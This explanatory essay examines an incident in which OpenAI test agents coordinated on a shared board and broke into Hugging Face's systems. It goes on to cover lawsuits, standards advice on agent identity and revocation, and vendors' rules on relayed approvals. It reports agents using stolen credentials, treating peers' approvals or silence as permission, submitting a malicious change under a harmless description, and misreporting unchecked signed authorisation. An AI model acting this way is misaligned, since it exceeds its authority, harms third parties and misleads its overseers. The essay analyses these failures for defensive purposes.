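The agents developed rules for managing their joint work, using GO to approve an action, HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO to block an action. One agent considered using a hacked system to e-mail the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none. A third agent found credentials for a cloud service, noted that no HOLD applied to them, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

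None of these approvals had any authority behind them. The test instructions let each agent attack one program through one specified flaw. If G*ᵢ* is what OpenAI authorised agent *i* to attack, then even the union

G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G₁₂₀₀

contains only test programs. Hugging Face isn't among them, so no number of agents could have put together an authorisation to attack it, even by unanimous vote. OpenAI couldn't have authorised the attack by itself either, because Hugging Face decides who may enter its servers. One agent recorded the limit exactly: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

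A VETO is safer to obey than a GO because it can only reduce what an agent does, so it can't take the agent beyond its authority. A compromised peer could still use vetoes to block legitimate work. A GO means only that a peer doesn't object. In the e-mail case, the rule did some good because the agent waited for an answer instead of treating silence as enough. The agent that allowed 40 seconds used the same rule to give itself permission.

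On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing messages so that others could check who had sent a GO, HOLD or VETO. At least 19 agents had posted public keys by the end of that day, and the board held 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name and posted the key. Nothing earlier confirmed that claim, and no key connected an agent to an approval from OpenAI. Although a key could speak for an agent in the "speaks for" logic, no agent spoke for OpenAI or Hugging Face.

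At least one agent ran a script because its instructions carried a signature. It hadn't checked the signature, but it then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. By checking, it could have learned who gave the instructions, but not whether anyone had the authority to give them.

The same confusion appeared in the investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a harmless-sounding description. When the researchers had an AI model review the case, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because the agent had approval from the board. The other agents' approval helps explain why the agent acted, but has no bearing on whether it was allowed to.

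Training may have made the agents too ready to accept such approvals. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and one researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this could explain why agents took requests on the board as instructions. The investigators didn't test the idea. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

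### Who is responsible

To repair the damage, engineers need to know which agent posted a credential, which agents read it and what they did next. They could mostly work this out from the logs. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact action that had produced them. But punishing or suing an agent would achieve nothing, since it has no money and stops running when its test ends. It is more practical to ask which people and organisations should have prevented the attack, and who should pay for it.

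OpenAI was responsible for all the agents, whether or not they acted as one, because it chose to run the tests, removed the safeguards and built the environment. The company calls the attack a "warning shot" and says its agents took dangerous actions that no human directed. That may well be true, but a firm can be at fault for failing to control a machine even if nobody told the machine to do harm.

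Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the incident. It sued OpenAI in late September under a California law against intentionally accessing computers without authorisation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group doesn't claim to have been hacked itself, and wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems. Its founder said the group sued partly because Hugging Face had indicated it wouldn't. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The word "intentionally" could be difficult to apply, because software chose the target and a court may have to decide whose intention counts.

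California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 defendants the state may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. Both claims concern the company's conduct, so the state may not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. It seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation.

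Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In its technical report, OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company could hardly have predicted that its agents would choose Hugging Face or which flaws they would find there. But its responders had seen agents exchanging messages and probing the network 11 days before the new board appeared, and knew on 5 July that agents had taken over the repository. The state therefore seems to have the stronger argument on whether another escape was foreseeable.

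The suit also covers more than the July incident. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems breaking into places they shouldn't. This partly supports OpenAI's reply but doesn't show that its precautions were good enough. As of reports in mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

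Other people's mistakes helped the agents. Some Hugging Face users and a user of another storage service had left their credentials where anyone could find them. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put an application online that required no login, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face's servers also had flaws. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, including records of the use of "any other accounts or services", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

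The servers accepted the exposed credentials, so the agents had permission in the technical sense, but the people who exposed the credentials hadn't authorized anyone to use them. They should have kept the credentials private and replaced any that leaked, and a customer whose data they had put at risk might reasonably complain. That doesn't make them responsible for the 700 agents, which they hadn't built and couldn't stop.

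## What standards bodies, governments and developers recommend

Standards bodies, governments and developers have published plenty of advice on AI agents, though none of the main documents is law. They mostly recommend identifying and authorizing each agent separately, but monitoring and testing agents as a group.

The Australian study by Reid and colleagues lists several controls for each way a system can fail. It leaves the choice to the organisation, because a failure that is trivial in one system may be serious in another. The government that paid for the study hasn't committed to any course of action. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, drew up a Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 specialists. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in a risk catalogue for the finance industry, describes how a compromise can spread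 between agents but doesn't recommend controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no standard for agent identity yet and is still working out what to recommend. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Much of the paper is questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of these comments and invites more on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".)

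### Different units for different jobs

Reid and colleagues give a separate identity to each running copy of an agent, the smallest unit available, so two copies of the records agent would have different identifiers. Each identifier should lead to a named person who is accountable for that agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, takes much the same view. It calls sharing credentials "a bad idea in all contexts", which is firmer than anything in the concept paper, but the post isn't binding.

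Linking each agent to its owner matters as much as giving it a separate identifier. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. If a reputation service counted each agent's recommendation separately, one owner could register 50 agents and have them all vouch for a 51st. The service therefore needs to count recommendations by owner, even though logs still need to identify each agent.

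Permissions need to be considered at a still finer level, the single action. Reid and colleagues, drawing on OWASP's Top 10, suggest checking an agent's authority each time it does something privileged, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They also suggest narrowing permissions at every step of a delegation. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido, gives similar remedies for what OWASP calls identity and privilege abuse, including isolated identities for agents and short-lived credentials limited to a task.

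In one entry, FINOS comes close to separating the damage an agent can cause from the authority it has. It warns that a compromised customer service agent could feed false information to a risk assessment agent and distort credit decisions. It also lists as a design flaw an agent inheriting privileges from the agents it interacts with. A bank can therefore plan for the customer service agent corrupting a loan decision without concluding that this agent is authorized to approve loans.

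Booth and colleagues ask how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources, since the answer may be more sensitive than any one of them. Permissions for each agent don't solve this problem. In the office assistant, the sales team might be allowed to see both a list of customers and a list of late payments, while the firm restricts a list of customers in financial trouble. A guard that checked the two lookups separately would allow both, even though together they could reveal the restricted information.

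Reid and colleagues treat the whole system as the unit for monitoring and testing. They want a record of every agent's actions and handoffs, but point out that some harms have no decisive step for the record to show. If many individually reasonable actions add up to a bad result, an investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group. They also recommend testing the agents together over several rounds, in the same arrangement they will run in.

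OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) likewise applies OWASP's list of threats to whole multi-agent systems. MAESTRO's *Overview*, part of a playbook that draws on the guide, describes dividing the system by architectural layer and then looking for threats that cross layers. This method suits weaknesses in shared memory or a shared machine, because they don't belong to any particular agent.

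An operator who shuts down an agent should also stop every agent below it in the delegation tree. Reid and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator pass the shutdown signal on to its sub-agents. As a fallback, sub-agents can have a time limit, and the platform can cap how many run at once.

| Purpose | Reid and colleagues | NIST | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each running agent, with a named owner | Each agent, bound to the user or system operating it | Weak authentication between agents is a risk factor |
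| Permission | Each agent, checked at each privileged action | Each agent, with tightly limited access | Each agent, with a clearly defined scope |
| Monitoring | Each agent's actions and the system as a whole | Each agent's actions, so that someone is accountable | Interactions between agents |
| Shutdown | An agent and all the agents it started | Credentials that expire when a short-lived agent does | A coordinated response across affected systems |

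None of the three recommends a common identity or a common set of permissions for a cluster.

### When nobody owns the whole system

This advice is easiest to follow when one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish that case from one where different organisations' agents meet under agreed rules, and one where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A firm can leave the first case without noticing, for example when a customer starts using a personal AI agent to write to the office assistant. The assistant is then exchanging messages with an agent that the firm doesn't control.

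The guidance doesn't specify who decides which agents form a cluster. Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean a division or even a team, so two departments of one firm might count as separate owners. They also say that a system's boundary is hard to define for testing, because agents and links change after the system goes live. Booth and colleagues ask whether agent identities should follow organisational boundaries, and they leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first stage. While the question remains open, agents may be grouped by default, as happened when ServiceNow's platform put newly published agents into the same team. A firm would be safer making one person responsible for the list of agents in each cluster, preferably someone who is also responsible for the data those agents can reach together.

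Shutdown is harder when agents have different owners. If another company runs the mailer, the firm can stop its own three agents and send the mailer no more work, but it can't cancel messages the mailer has already queued. For organisations with a common agreement, Reid and colleagues suggest a response plan agreed in advance and automatic limits that slow or pause the whole platform when activity passes a threshold. On the open internet, no operator can stop a failure that is spreading through several platforms. Anyone who tried might also be liable for interrupting other people's business, since their legal protection is unclear.

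Taking back a permission is difficult even if everyone cooperates. Reid and colleagues give the example of a firm that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for days, and in that time someone corrects the limit to $10,000 in the firm's access system. But the purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Because the supplier is another organisation, the firm can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

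Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the firm time to withdraw. Neither measure helps if the agent has passed its permission to other agents that the firm can't contact. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across different systems, as one way to revoke agents' identities, but it works only for systems that use it. Reid and colleagues write that when a credential on the open internet is no longer valid, nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it.

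The usual substitute for immediate revocation is to make credentials expire quickly. A credential that lasts an hour can keep working for almost an hour after someone decides to withdraw it. A one-minute lifetime cuts that delay to less than a minute, but an agent that runs all day must then renew its credential 1,440 times, and it stops working if the renewal service fails.

### Approvals that another agent passes on

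Separate credentials let a database identify which agent sent a request, but the agents still have to judge one another's messages. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their models' behaviour and train the models to follow them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows an AI agent to be a user whose instructions Claude follows, because users are defined by their role in the conversation. But if an agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain can't expand anyone's authority. Claude should check important approvals against other available information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible, and should be wary of appeals to urgency or special authority.

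Anthropic reasons that a group of agents can be trusted only as far as its members are willing to check one another. If each agent accepts the others' reports that someone has approved an action, an attacker who fools one agent fools them all. The rule is therefore meant to make the group behave less like a single agent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks sources of instructions in an order that OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. A model needs this kind of ranking because its aims can conflict, for instance when helping a user would harm someone else. By default, quoted text, files and tool outputs have no authority. The model can use them as information, but it shouldn't obey instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to. OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026, and none of the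 changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concerns messages between agents.

Suppose the planner tells the mailer that the sales manager has approved sending the customer list to an outside auditor. Under Anthropic's rule, the mailer can take everyday tasks from the planner, but the planner has no authority to approve an export, so its message is only a report of the manager's approval. Since nobody can recall a sent e-mail, the mailer should look for confirmation, such as an entry by the manager in the firm's approval system. It needn't seek confirmation for a routine reply if the manager has left those to the planner.

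Under OpenAI's rule, the result depends more on how the developer connected the two agents. If the planner's message reaches the mailer as tool output, it has no authority by default, and the mailer should treat the approval as a claim. If the developer delivers it as a user's message, it has a user's authority, and the mailer may well send the list. The developer can prevent this with a higher-ranking instruction that customer data may leave only with a recorded approval from a named employee. With that instruction, the mailer should do the same thing under both companies' rules.

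Anthropic's rule is the better default for a careless developer because it applies however the message arrives. But a model that follows it will sometimes delay work that the manager did approve, and neither rule gives the mailer a way to verify the approval. The firm has to provide one, such as an approval record that the mailer can read but the planner can't write to.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass only specific structured fields between steps, like the fixed categories that the firm could impose on the reader, and says this greatly reduces the risk of planted instructions but doesn't remove it. A field marked "approved: yes" leaves less room for a planted instruction than a paragraph does, but if the planner fills it in, it is still only the planner's report that approval was given. Two organisations' agents could also interpret the same label differently,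 and Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example.

Both sets of rules also rely on the model to follow them, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. The agents that accepted one another's GO messages in July 2026 came from a company with a published chain of command. A firm that must protect its customer list still needs a check outside the model, in the mail server. Experiments have shown that such checks can stop an action there after an agent's judgement has failed.

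### The cost of treating every agent separately

Developers can reasonably object that these controls take work. Someone must issue and renew each agent's credentials, write rules for what it may do, and find out why one of several checks rejected a legitimate request. NIST acknowledges that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get it running. An assistant that only drafts internal meeting notes may not justify a week of work on its permissions.

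The objection that checks slow agents down applies mainly to checks by people. Suppose the office assistant handles 500 messages a day and takes four privileged actions for each. Software that takes 20 milliseconds per check would finish all 2,000 checks in 40 seconds, while a person who takes 30 seconds per check would need nearly 17 hours.

People asked to approve that much will stop reading. NIST compares the result to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until the person accepts one. Requiring more approvals can therefore reduce protection. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how much each reviewer handles, leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules, and slipping known bad requests into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. In the office assistant, a person might approve only messages that contain customer data, which could be a handful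 a day.

A firm can also reduce the cost by running fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise considering whether a language model in a fixed sequence of steps could do the task instead of an autonomous agent. If the planner always follows the same steps, ordinary software could replace it, which would remove one set of credentials and the agent most useful to an attacker.

A single service identity, one account that several agents use, is easiest to justify when the agents are identical in every way that matters for security. Suppose the firm starts 20 copies of an agent to summarise old contracts. They run on one machine, read the same folder and can't contact anything else. An attacker who takes over one copy gets everything the other 19 could provide, because all 20 have the same permissions. Giving each copy its own key wouldn't reduce what the attacker could reach.

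If the copies share one key and one of them begins to write false summaries, the logs won't reliably show which one, since a label that each copy adds to its own requests could be wrong or forged. The firm also couldn't cut off that copy without cutting off the rest. These drawbacks may be acceptable for 20 summarisers that the firm can restart in a minute. A shared key would be a poor choice for agents that make payments, where an investigator has to establish which agent did what.

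Often the firm needn't choose, because it can write one set of rules for the role of contract summariser and have software issue each copy its own short-lived credential under that role. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, an existing framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, for this purpose. The firm then writes rules for each role rather than each agent, so adding a 21st copy takes almost no extra work. It still has to set up and maintain the system that issues the credentials, which is a real burden for a small company, though a cloud provider may be able to supply that system.

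A common owner and purpose aren't enough to justify giving agents a single identity. The office assistant's four agents have both, but if they shared one account, the reader agent, which opens mail from strangers, would have direct access to the customer list.
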